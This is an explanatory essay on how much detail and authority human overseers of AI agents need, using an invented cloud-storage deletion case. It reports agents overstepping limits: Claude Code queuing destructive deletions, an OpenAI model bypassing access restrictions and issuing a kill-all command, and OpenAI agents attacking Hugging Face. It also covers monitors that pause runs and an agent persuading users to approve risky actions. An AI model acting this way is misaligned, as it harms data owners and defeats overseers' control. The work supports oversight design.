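# How much detail and authority human overseers of AI agents should have

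## What an overseer sees and what an overseer can do

Human oversight of AI agents means noticing and correcting what they do wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands to a computer). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its own agent products as able to write and run code, manage files and carry a task across several applications, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and waits. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), there is no agreed definition of an agent, so the company counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

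An overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting an agent's mistakes, either the agent's own user or someone an organisation has appointed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Overseers need to see what the agent is doing to monitor and validate it, and they need the power to intervene or override, so anyone who designs an agent product has to decide what overseers can see and what they can do.

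People were overseeing self-running machines before AI agents existed. Engineers in process control and robotics call it supervisory control when a machine runs by itself and a person either occasionally checks and adjusts it, or gives an instruction, waits for the report and gives the next one. With AI agents, much of what the overseer has to review is text, and there is a lot of it.

### The trace and its length

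An overseer works mostly from the trace, the available record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the trace of an agent that writes software contains tool calls with their arguments, the results, and commentary in ordinary language. A tool call is a request to a tool, such as to open a file or run a command, and its arguments are the details, such as which file to open.

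The commentary can be wrong about what happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza and side dishes. The log showed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

OpenAI's *Tracing*, a manual page for the company's trace viewer, describes an agent that ran for 97 seconds and started two sub-agents (agents that each take on part of the task). Together they produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The session used 252,468 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Only 2,699 of these were output. The rest were input, and presumably much of that was the same material sent back into the models before each response. OpenAI estimates that a token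 is about three-quarters of an English word. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that people silently read non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At those rates, a person would need eight or nine minutes to read the output of this 97-second run, not counting anything the tools returned.

Tool results often make up most of an agent's transcript. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failures in agents that search for information, the average trace ran to 65,100 tokens, of which 49,100 came from tools. Reading the average trace would take nearly three and a half hours, and the median trace about two. Long research tasks produce far more text. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines a run in which an agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper.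 The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, and the whole run generated about 13 million tokens. At the speed people read prose, that would take some 680 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. This is only a rough gauge, since code and log output are not prose and no sensible reviewer would read all of it. But as Pilditch and colleagues point out, reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts.

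Having the full record on screen may not help much either. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) collected coding-agent logs that averaged 35,664 lines. They gave five people a plain log viewer and ten minutes to find five things, such as a run that repeated one command at least twenty times. Together, the five people found 2 of 25, compared with 21 when they used a viewer that drew each run as a graph. The size of the gap means little because the study was tiny, everyone used the plain viewer first, and the questions suited a visual display. Even so, the participants found very little in the plain viewer despite having the complete record.

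### Four levels of description

Somebody has to decide how much detail to give overseers about the agent's work. Most of what they see falls into four levels: the goal, the plan, the step and the single action.

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud storage bill. The agent plans to move unused files to a cheaper archive, then issues a command to delete the wrong folder.

| Level | What the overseer reads in the invented storage case |
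|---|---|
| Goal | Cut the monthly storage bill by 30 per cent without losing anything that people still use. |
| Plan | Find folders that nobody has opened for a year; copy them to the archive; check the copies; delete the originals; report the saving. |
| Step | Deleting the originals of the archived project files. |
| Action | Delete the folder `projects` and everything in it, without asking for confirmation. |

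The agent had copied `projects-old`, but this year's work is in `projects`, which has no copy. The first three rows would be the same if the agent had picked the right folder, and even in the fourth, a reader could spot the mistake only by remembering the name of the archived folder.

Real displays mix levels of detail. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft Research system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, shows the task at the top, then the planned steps, then a line for each action. The user can collapse a group of actions into a summary. Moving from a summary to the evidence beneath it is called drill-down.

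Incidents similar to the storage case have also happened in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (a pod is a small bundle of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published this account in an article promoting the check, though the near miss itself is unflattering to the company.

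### The powers an overseer may hold

Command authority is the set of powers an overseer may use over an agent. The six main powers differ mostly in when they apply and what happens if the overseer does nothing.

Before the run, an overseer can set limits. The company in the storage example could withhold permission to delete anything, or permit deletion only in folders with a verified copy. An overseer can also edit the plan, for instance by cutting the deletion step and leaving the originals in place for a month.

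During the run, an overseer may have to approve actions, in which case the agent waits until the overseer says yes. With a veto in the narrow sense, the agent announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless somebody objects. Many products merge the two into one prompt with an accept and a reject button. An overseer can also take over, doing part of the work by hand, such as selecting a folder, before handing control back, or stop the run entirely.

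Magentic-UI users can edit the plan before it starts, take over the browser at any point, and must approve actions that the agent cannot undo. Under the EU's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers of high-risk systems should have similar powers to intervene, to reverse or override what the system does, and to disregard its output. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency off-switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents, particularly when they take irreversible actions. For example, stopping the storage agent after the deletion would not recover what it had deleted.

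Levels of detail and powers combine into a few recognisable forms of oversight. In action-level review, the overseer inspects or approves actions one at a time, such as a command or an e-mail. In plan-level review, the overseer inspects or approves the agent's plan, before or during the work. In strategic oversight, the overseer sets goals, limits and priorities and judges the results, without directing individual actions.

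### Detail and authority are separate choices

Detail and authority often go together, because a person who has to approve every command will see every command. But a person can also have a lot of one and little of the other, and existing jobs include all four combinations of high or low detail with high or low authority.

| | Much authority | Little authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Much detail** | A developer who runs a coding agent with manual approval and sees each command before it runs | An evaluator who reads the transcript after the run has ended |
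| **Little detail** | An administrator who sets permission rules for all of an organisation's agents | An operator who fixes an agent's operational problems over a chat line but does not direct its work |

The developer's position was the standard one in Claude Code until August 2026, when Anthropic began putting new sessions on several of its plans under an automatic check instead. Pilditch and colleagues built their software for the evaluator, who can read every recorded turn but cannot change any of them. The administrator is in the opposite position. At Garner Health, which Anthropic names as a customer, administrators made the automatic check the default for all 550 employees. That decision applies to every agent those employees run, and nobody had to look at a command to make it. The research run with the 79 sub-agents had a chat-line operator, who was available over Telegram to sort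 out operational problems, sent 57 messages, and did not steer the research. The role did not require reading the trace, although the operator may well have had access to it.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve individual actions less often and interrupt the agent more. Anthropic reports that new users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share is above 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar period, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change of strategy by people who are still watching, but the counts don't measure whether they interrupted at the moments that mattered.

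How much an overseer sees and how much an overseer can do are separate choices, but not every pairing works, because a power is of little use to someone who lacks the knowledge to exercise it.

### Four kinds of overseer

The most common overseer is probably a user watching their own agent. Mitchell and colleagues observe that products that ask for approval while they run blur the line between user and overseer. The user ends up trying to get a job done while also guarding against the tool doing it. Users have the large advantage of knowing what they meant, but they also have other things to do. Eight of the twelve people in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later. Developers who reviewed their agents' work in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) settled for good-enough checks by rule of thumb and did not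 try to learn everything the agent had done.

An operator of many agents has less attention for each. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, mentions a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once, and complains that such a screen shows neither how far each agent has got nor how a decision in one terminal affects the work in another. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the operator's problem as one of allocation, which involves deciding which agents to check and when an agent should pause and ask. An operator with many agents depends on escalation, in which an agent or an automatic check passes a decision to a person.

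Auditors review a run after it has ended, so they have time to read closely but can only influence the next run. The work can still be heavy. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, three researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises to understand an incident in which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

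Managers set policy on which agents the organisation uses, what those agents may access and which actions need a person's approval. They mostly see totals and incident reports.

In the storage example, the user is the engineer who typed the request. An operator might watch that agent and a dozen others on one screen. The auditor arrives the following week to find out why `projects` is empty. Some months earlier, a manager had decided that agents could delete folders.

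### What the choice has to balance

Each of these people can be given too much detail and authority, or too little. Too much detail wears out an overseer's attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Detail may also lead to meddling, if an overseer who sees every command starts to dictate commands that the agent was handling well.

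With too little detail, approval can become a formality. The overseer loses situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) and falls into overreliance, accepting the agent's work when it is wrong. In one interface, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors was too long to get through, while a summary of the process could hide mistakes in how the agent had carried it out.

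The storage agent poses the same difficulty. An overseer who approves every command may have clicked through two hundred harmless ones before reaching the one involving `projects`, while an overseer who approves only the plan will see a sensible plan that doesn't name the folder.

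## Levels of description and the errors each reveals

A longer plan would have exposed the storage agent's mistake only if it had named the folders. The problem was the plan's level of description, meaning how coarsely it described the agent's work. One account is coarser than another if it would stay the same when details in the other changed. The storage plan, for example, would have read the same whichever folder the agent picked.

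A description's level is different from the amount of information it contains, though the two are easy to confuse. A command to delete `projects` is half a line long and at the finest level, while a forty-page migration plan is much coarser. An overseer who gets two hundred commands instead of twenty has more information at the same level.

An explanation gives the reason for an agent's action, and it can be wrong even when the description of the action is right. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. By that definition, a screen with the complete log can still have poor transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) points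 out that some engineers use the word for nearly the opposite, a remote-control link so smooth that the operator forgets there is a machine in between.

### The abstraction hierarchy

Research on nuclear safety produced a systematic way of relating levels to one another. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, recount how researchers at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory began by studying the reliability of plant equipment and realised that they had to consider the operators too. After reviewing 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents, the researchers concluded that the errors behind them arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen, or could not have. A designer who lists the likely faults and displays what an operator needs for each one will not have provided for these situations.

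Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy describes the same system at several levels, each in different terms, starting from what the system has to do. Each level gives the reason for the level below and the means of achieving the level above. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of a broken television. The repairer first looks at its general functions and finds that the power supply has failed, then examines only the components that serve the power supply.

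The number of levels depends on the field. Vicente and Rasmussen use five for process control in installations such as power stations. The right-hand column below shows the same five levels for the storage case.

| Level | In a process plant | In the storage case |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | A bill 30 per cent lower, with nothing lost that people still use |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | All data that leave main storage are in the archive |
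| Generalised function | Basic functions, such as heating or cooling | Finding, copying, checking and deleting |
| Physical function | Components, what they can do and how they connect | Folders, the archive, the access log and the agent's permissions |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | Folder names and paths |

The agent copies and checks before it deletes because whatever leaves main storage has to be in the archive. An overseer who can move between rows in this way, asking why the agent takes a step and how it meets a requirement, can ask whether any given action does the job that justifies it.

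The goal, plan, step and action levels of a typical agent display only partly work like this. A step is often just a group of consecutive actions. Vicente and Rasmussen caution that people can also zoom in and out of a hierarchy of parts and wholes, but the parts they find may be unrelated to the goal they care about. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent systems and found three common displays, all of which follow the order of events: clickable steps linked to screenshots, a log embedded in the screenshots with a slider, and playback of screenshots alone. Someone who opens a step called "Deleting originals" finds its commands, but not the condition that makes each command right.

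This may affect how people search for errors. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of programmers, professional troubleshooters and nuclear operators who started with a general view of the problem and gradually narrowed it down. Zhou and colleagues' participants mostly went through the agent's history from beginning to end. The tasks and people were too different for a fair comparison, but a display arranged by time offers few other ways to search.

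### Five errors in the storage case

The four ordinary levels reveal different errors. The table lists five errors the storage agent could make and whether an attentive reader would notice each one at each level. The cases are invented, and the entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Error | Goal | Plan | Step | Single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal: the agent drops the condition that nobody may lose files in use | Yes, if the display shows the goal as the agent understood it | Sometimes, if the plan has no check for use | Rarely | No |
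| Bad plan: the agent intends to delete the originals before checking the copies | No | Yes | Yes, for a reader who follows the order | Only by piecing the order together |
| Faulty execution: the agent deletes `projects` instead of `projects-old` | No | No | No | Yes, for a reader who knows which folder has a copy |
| Unstated assumption: the agent takes the access log to cover every use of a file | No | The rule is visible, the assumption behind it is not | No | Only for a reader who knows what the log omits |
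| Harmful sequence: the agent clears the version history, then compresses the photographs | No | Yes, if the plan lists both | Only for a reader who remembers the earlier step | No, when read one at a time |

Many displays put the user's request at the top of the screen. This cannot reveal a wrong goal, because the error is in how the agent interpreted the request. The overseer needs to see the agent's restatement of the request, though even that is only evidence, not proof, of the goal the agent is pursuing.

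In the case of the unstated assumption, the agent plans to archive folders that nobody has opened for a year. Suppose the access log records when people open files but not when programs do. The payroll program reads one of the folders every night, but the log shows no activity. The plan and every command that carries it out look sensible. An overseer might discover the problem by asking why the agent believes that nobody uses the folder and then checking the evidence, but none of the four levels of description prompts that question.

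Storage services often keep earlier versions of a file so that people can restore them, and those versions cost money. In the harmful sequence, the agent first saves money by deleting these versions and switching the feature off, which does no harm while the current files are intact. Later it replaces the photographs with smaller, lower-quality copies, which would do no harm if people could still restore the originals. Together, the two steps destroy every original photograph, and an overseer may have approved both commands after reading each one carefully.

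### More detail does not always reveal more

An overseer can miss errors even at the finest level of description, the complete list of actions. A patient reader of the whole list could find both commands about the photographs. But an overseer who approves actions one at a time might see those commands hours apart, and the harm depends on how they combine. The list also doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the right goal, since the same commands could serve a wrong one, or whether a deletion meets a condition set elsewhere.

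OpenAI ran into both problems with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one test in which the company told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose participants submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It followed the benchmark's instructions, and got past restrictions on outside access to do so. Any ordinary participant would submit to GitHub, so an overseer could recognise this as a mistake only by knowing about the Slack instruction.

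In a separate case, OpenAI reported that each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the misses were all of low severity. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI gives no numbers, graded the severity itself, and notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour. In one of the misses, the model issued a command that would have ended every process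 it was allowed to end on its machine if the command had not timed out. Anyone reading individual commands would have noticed that one, so checks on individual actions are still useful alongside monitoring of whole sequences.

### Displays that show broken relationships

Ecological interface design is Vicente and Rasmussen's method for building displays from the abstraction hierarchy. When a plant works properly, certain relationships hold between its measurements because of the laws of physics and the way engineers built it. Vicente and Rasmussen call these relationships constraints, and treat a fault as a violation of one or more of them.

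In a water tank, inflow minus outflow has to equal the rate at which the tank fills. If the tank leaks, all three gauges may show ordinary values even though the readings don't balance. An operator needs all three quantities to detect the leak, and a display that shows the balance between them graphically saves the operator the arithmetic. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display has to cover every constraint that matters to the plant's goals. In a companion paper, Vicente and Rasmussen criticise the usual practice of giving each sensor its own indicator, because the properties that matter to the goals of a complex plant cannot be observed directly. An agent's log, with a line for each tool call, has much the same weakness.

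According to the table above, a reader can catch the deletion of `projects` only at the level of the single action. With this method, a display of the abstract function could also reveal it by showing just two figures, the amount of data that has a checked copy and the amount the agent is about to delete. If `projects-old` holds 400 gigabytes and `projects` holds 900, the display would show 400 against 900 just before the mistake. The overseer would not have to read any folder names, and the display would be shorter than the plan. An ordinary plan or step hides the error because it describes what the agent intends, whereas the two figures compare what it has done with what it is about to do.

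This works only if somebody has thought of the constraint. Physics supplies many of the constraints in a power station, but in office work people have to write most of them down, and an agent researching a paper has no constraint as clear as a conservation law. The comparison would also miss a mix-up between two folders of the same size. The figures have to come from the storage service, because an agent that has confused two folders may well report matching figures. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an agent's work verifiable only when evidence outside the model's own account can confirm its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects.

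A second aim of ecological interface design is to let people see a problem without working it out. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied more than ten times as much as the judgements by eye, because some of the errors were enormous. Vicente and Rasmussen advise against generalising too far from such results. They also acknowledge that people may not notice information on the screen, or may misinterpret it.

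They claimed only preliminary support for their own framework, from a first experiment with a simulated plant. The experiment compared a display of the plant's physical components, such as pumps, valves and heated water, with one that also showed its higher-level functions.

Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, come closer to the situation of someone watching an AI agent. In the first two, added displays showed what the automatic controls were doing alongside the components they controlled. With these displays, operators found the work less demanding and responded faster when something went wrong. In the second, the plant's automation also gave spoken messages, and operators rated their situation awareness higher when the messages included the cause of a failure as well as what had failed.

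In the third experiment, an automatic system started up the whole plant from cold. In one condition, operators had to work out the state of the plant from its process readings. In the other, they also had two displays showing the system's past and current activities, its alerts and its upcoming actions. The extra displays did not measurably improve situation awareness, workload or success at the task. Operators detected fewer process deviations and did less checking when they had the displays.

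Perhaps they were watching the record of what the automation did when they should have been watching the plant. The web user who trusted the agent's log over the shopping cart made a similar mistake. The added displays showed the automation's activity rather than the plant's purposes and balances, so the result is not evidence against ecological interface design. But it is a reason to doubt that an activity log always helps an overseer.

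### Adding reasons and expected results

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army Research Laboratory, deals with what an interface should tell people about the agent itself. It borrows its structure from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which runs from perception through comprehension to projection. The model accordingly has three levels of information:

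- the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions
- its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account
- the results it expects, with the chance of success and any uncertainty

An interface could provide all three levels for a single command or for a whole plan, so they do not run from coarse to fine. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

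In the storage case, the agent might display that it is about to delete `projects` because the folder has a copy in the archive, and that it expects a lower bill and no lost files. An alert overseer could check the reason and find that it is false. The expected result would only reassure the overseer, because the agent has not detected that it confused two folders.

Chen and colleagues judge an interface by whether people accept the agent's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. They do not expect transparency to always raise trust, because people should trust an agent less if the interface shows that it is unreliable.

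*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested this with people who directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. The interface showed only the basic plans in one block, added the agent's reasoning in another, and added both the agent's reasoning and uncertainty in the remaining one. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants received that information in messages, so they could catch the error by comparing the messages with the plan.

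Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency, and neither workload nor response time increased. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defence review, breaks the gain down by the type of information shown. Participants correctly accepted the agent's recommendation 87% of the time when they saw its reasoning, an increase of 11% over seeing only the basic plan. Adding information about uncertainty brought this to 89%, which was not a reliable difference, so almost all the benefit on this measure came from the reasons. The reasons may have helped because they showed which factors the agent had weighed, such as speed and coverage, so a participant could see what it had left out.

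The results of the other four studies in Bhaskara's review are not fully consistent with this one. Giving the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but two studies found that further information made it worse. In one study, a convoy's route planner recommended changing route because of dense fog. At the highest level of transparency, it also displayed how old the fog report was. The report's age was relevant, but people could not tell what an hour-old report of fog implied, and the researchers thought that displaying the age had created ambiguity.

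Results also conflict on the effects of showing an agent's uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the interface included it. In a study of a robotic squad member, showing the agent's reasoning raised trust, but showing its uncertainty did not. Situation awareness in that study improved when the interface showed reasons and predictions, but not when it also showed uncertainty. Showing uncertainty raised perceived usability in Mercado and colleagues' study and lowered it in another study of unmanned vehicles. These experiments used different tasks and displayed uncertainty in different ways, from sentences to half-transparent icons, so graphic design may partly explain the conflict.

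Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed a wider range of experiments, 17 in all, just over half of them military. The results tended to favour transparency, most clearly where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it with the power to intervene. The evidence was less favourable where people only monitored the agent. Workload rose in only two experiments, in one of them apparently because there was more text to read. Van de Merwe's later dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports a similar pattern for ships that avoid collisions automatically, with effects on situation awareness and performance but not on workload.

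Results for situation awareness were more mixed across the 17 experiments, partly because of how it was measured. One experiment found an improvement when it tested what people knew about the situation, but not when it asked them to rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the ratings reflect confidence more than knowledge. They also point out that 71% of the studies used people without expertise in the field, usually students or members of the public, and that samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

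The findings probably apply best to language-model agents when the agent stops and proposes a plan. A person then has something definite to accept or reject, and can see from the reasons what the agent has overlooked. It is much less clear that adding reasons would leave workload unchanged during a long agent run. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment compared two plans on a handful of factors, using a text box and a small diagram, while a search agent's trace can be tens of thousands of words long.

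In the vehicle experiments, the reasons were part of a scenario that the researchers controlled, but a language model generates its stated reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, and they may omit or misdescribe what led to the action. Zhu and Cai argue that verification has to compare the observed state of the world with the objective and the applicable constraints, not just ask the model whether it succeeded. If the storage agent justifies deleting `projects` by saying that a copy exists, the overseer can look for `projects` in the archive's own list of files.

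## The powers an overseer holds and the knowledge each requires

If an overseer checks the archive's list and does not find `projects`, they know that the storage agent is about to make a serious mistake. That is enough to reject the deletion or stop the run, but not to correct the work, because the overseer may not know which folder the agent meant or what it has already moved. The six powers require different amounts of knowledge and leave the overseer different amounts of time to get it.

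### What each power demands

An overseer sets limits before the run, so there is usually time to think and to ask colleagues. To set them well, the overseer needs to know what the agent can reach, which losses nobody could reverse, and how many ways there are to cause them, but doesn't need to predict what the agent will do. A ban on deleting files would have saved `projects` but might not have saved the photographs, because the agent could still have overwritten them with smaller copies.

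When the agent has to wait for approval, the overseer can take as long to decide as the work can wait. To decide well, the overseer needs to know what the action will change and whether that serves the goal. For the deletion, the overseer must know which folder has a checked copy. The overseer doesn't need to think of a better action, since the agent has to look for one after a refusal.

A veto requires much the same judgement, but within a time limit. The agent goes ahead if nobody objects, so an overseer who is away has in effect agreed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning. If the chance to override lasts only a split second, the overseer may not manage to press the button at all. The length of the veto window should therefore depend on how long the relevant check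 takes. If it takes two minutes to look up a folder in the archive, a thirty-second window doesn't give the overseer time to check that the agent is deleting the right one.

Editing a plan requires more knowledge, because the overseer has to supply something better and know what else depends on the part being changed. Suppose an overseer moves the deletions ahead of the checks on the copies so that the saving shows up in this month's bill. The plan still contains every step, but the agent will now delete originals before anyone knows whether the copies are sound. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) leaves open how an agent should respond when one requested change leads to a series of others.

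Taking over is usually the most demanding power, since the overseer has to continue the agent's work from where it stopped. For the storage job, the overseer must know which folders the agent has copied, which copies it has checked and which commands are still running, as well as how to do the job by hand. In an emergency, there may be only seconds to find out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, so this power may become harder to use the longer the agent works well. A brief takeover can be much easier, since someone who takes over the browser to type in a password needs to understand only that page.

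An emergency stop can be right even when the overseer knows very little. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is about to cause harm, *H* the loss that stopping now would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping needlessly. On average, stopping is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If losing a folder would cost the company £50,000 and a needless pause would cost £100 of an engineer's time, the threshold is about 0.2 per cent. An overseer who sees unexpected deletions and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of harm should stop the agent, even without knowing which folder is in danger or why. An edit has no such low threshold, because it has to be better than pausing, and a wrong edit can itself do damage.

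Sterz and colleagues give the example of a factory robot milliseconds away from injuring a worker. In their view, a person who hits the stop button by reflex has made a real decision.

The decision to stop an agent is harder when stopping is itself dangerous. Gaube and colleagues mention air traffic control, where nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. An office agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records duplicated and others missing. It is better for the designer to work out beforehand how the agent can halt safely, because the overseer won't have time. Even the simplest stop depends on some sign of trouble, and Feng and colleagues ask what monitoring would tell a person when to switch off an agent that otherwise runs alone.

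### Four conditions for effective oversight

Power and knowledge are two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues, whose fields are computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, set for effective oversight. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
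- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risks, the possible interventions and their likely results
- self-control, the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, wanting to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests their due

Causal power does not include what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as pressing a broken stop button or speaking up in a workplace that ignores the overseer. Epistemic access need not be complete, as long as the overseer knows enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. Overseers can lose self-control because of exhaustion or because of the job itself. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even if the overseer is willing and well informed.

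An overseer can have the wrong intentions without any malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who uses an AI system to choose job candidates and also has to guard against its unfairness. Correcting the unfairness may mean inviting people who look less suitable on paper, which conflicts with the manager's task of inviting only the best. Users who watch their own agents have a similar conflict, since they want the job finished. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may make them more attentive, but an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of interfaces and jobs. It says that designers may not be able to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

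The first three conditions match a common philosophical account of moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues therefore hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible for reducing the risk and have fitting intentions.

This is a definition rather than an experimental finding, and it depends heavily on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues left them vague on purpose, because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they do not try to say how much is enough. How much an overseer needs to know depends partly on the power in question. A person watching a dozen agents might know enough to use the stop button well but far too little to use an edit button on the same screen.

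### Authority without knowledge, responsibility without power

An overseer who has to approve every deletion but doesn't know which folders have copies can't tell which deletions would permanently lose data. This person has causal power, because the agent waits for an answer, and may well have self-control and good intentions, but lacks the knowledge needed to make approval a meaningful check. Overseers can also start approving out of habit after many requests, but this one's approval would be uninformed from the first request.

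Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that can do so only after a user gives a simple approval, and they consider the risks similar. Requiring approval reduces risk only if the approver can tell when to refuse. They also worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

Approval without a real check can leave an organisation worse off than no approval at all, if other staff believe someone is checking and drop other safeguards. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control.

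In the opposite case, an overseer is responsible for harm they can't prevent. M. C. Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this a moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and the person nearest to an automated system similarly takes the blame for its failures. Gaube and colleagues, citing Elish, describe overseers as scapegoats for designers or organisations.

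Suppose the company makes a night-shift operator answerable for all its storage agents. The operator sees an alarm and presses stop, but the agent finishes its current batch of deletions before halting. The incident report may name the operator, but on Sterz and colleagues' account the operator was not morally responsible for failing to prevent the loss, because the stop button was a pseudo-option.

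A lack of power may also affect how people see their own knowledge. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This doesn't show that they actually knew less. But people who believe they can't change an outcome may have less reason to learn about it, so taking away an overseer's power could also leave the overseer knowing less.

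Each mismatch has two remedies. The company can show the approver which folders have copies, or drop the approval step and allow deletion only where a copy exists. It can give the night operator a stop control that works immediately, or hold whoever allowed agents to delete in batches responsible. Sterz and colleagues' account also lets several people share responsibility, so naming an overseer does not relieve a company of responsibility if it had the power and knowledge to prevent the loss.

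### What scales of autonomy leave out

Engineers have long ranked automated systems by how much they leave to people. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on controlling undersea robots. Its ten levels run from a person doing the work to a computer deciding everything. In the middle, the computer acts if a person approves. One level higher, it announces its action in time for the person to prevent it. Above that, it acts without giving the person that chance, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards.

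Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents has five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that a developer can choose the level independently of the agent's abilities, they imagine an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and gets the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| User's role | What the user does | What the user can control |
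|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The whole course of the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Can edit the plan and the results, and take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback, preferences and direction | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit directly |
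| 4. Approver | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off on important actions | Can choose beforehand which actions need approval, then approve or reject them |
| 5. Observer | Follows the agent through its activity logs | Has only an emergency off-switch |

The user has less authority in each role from the first to the fifth, but does not necessarily see less detail. An observer with a complete log may see every command, while an approver may see only one line that says "Delete the archived originals". Feng and colleagues give examples of what users see: the collaborator has full visibility of the agent's work, and the approver sees the plan, although the agent does not ask for comments on it. But the level depends on how involved the user is, so two approvers could have very different screens.

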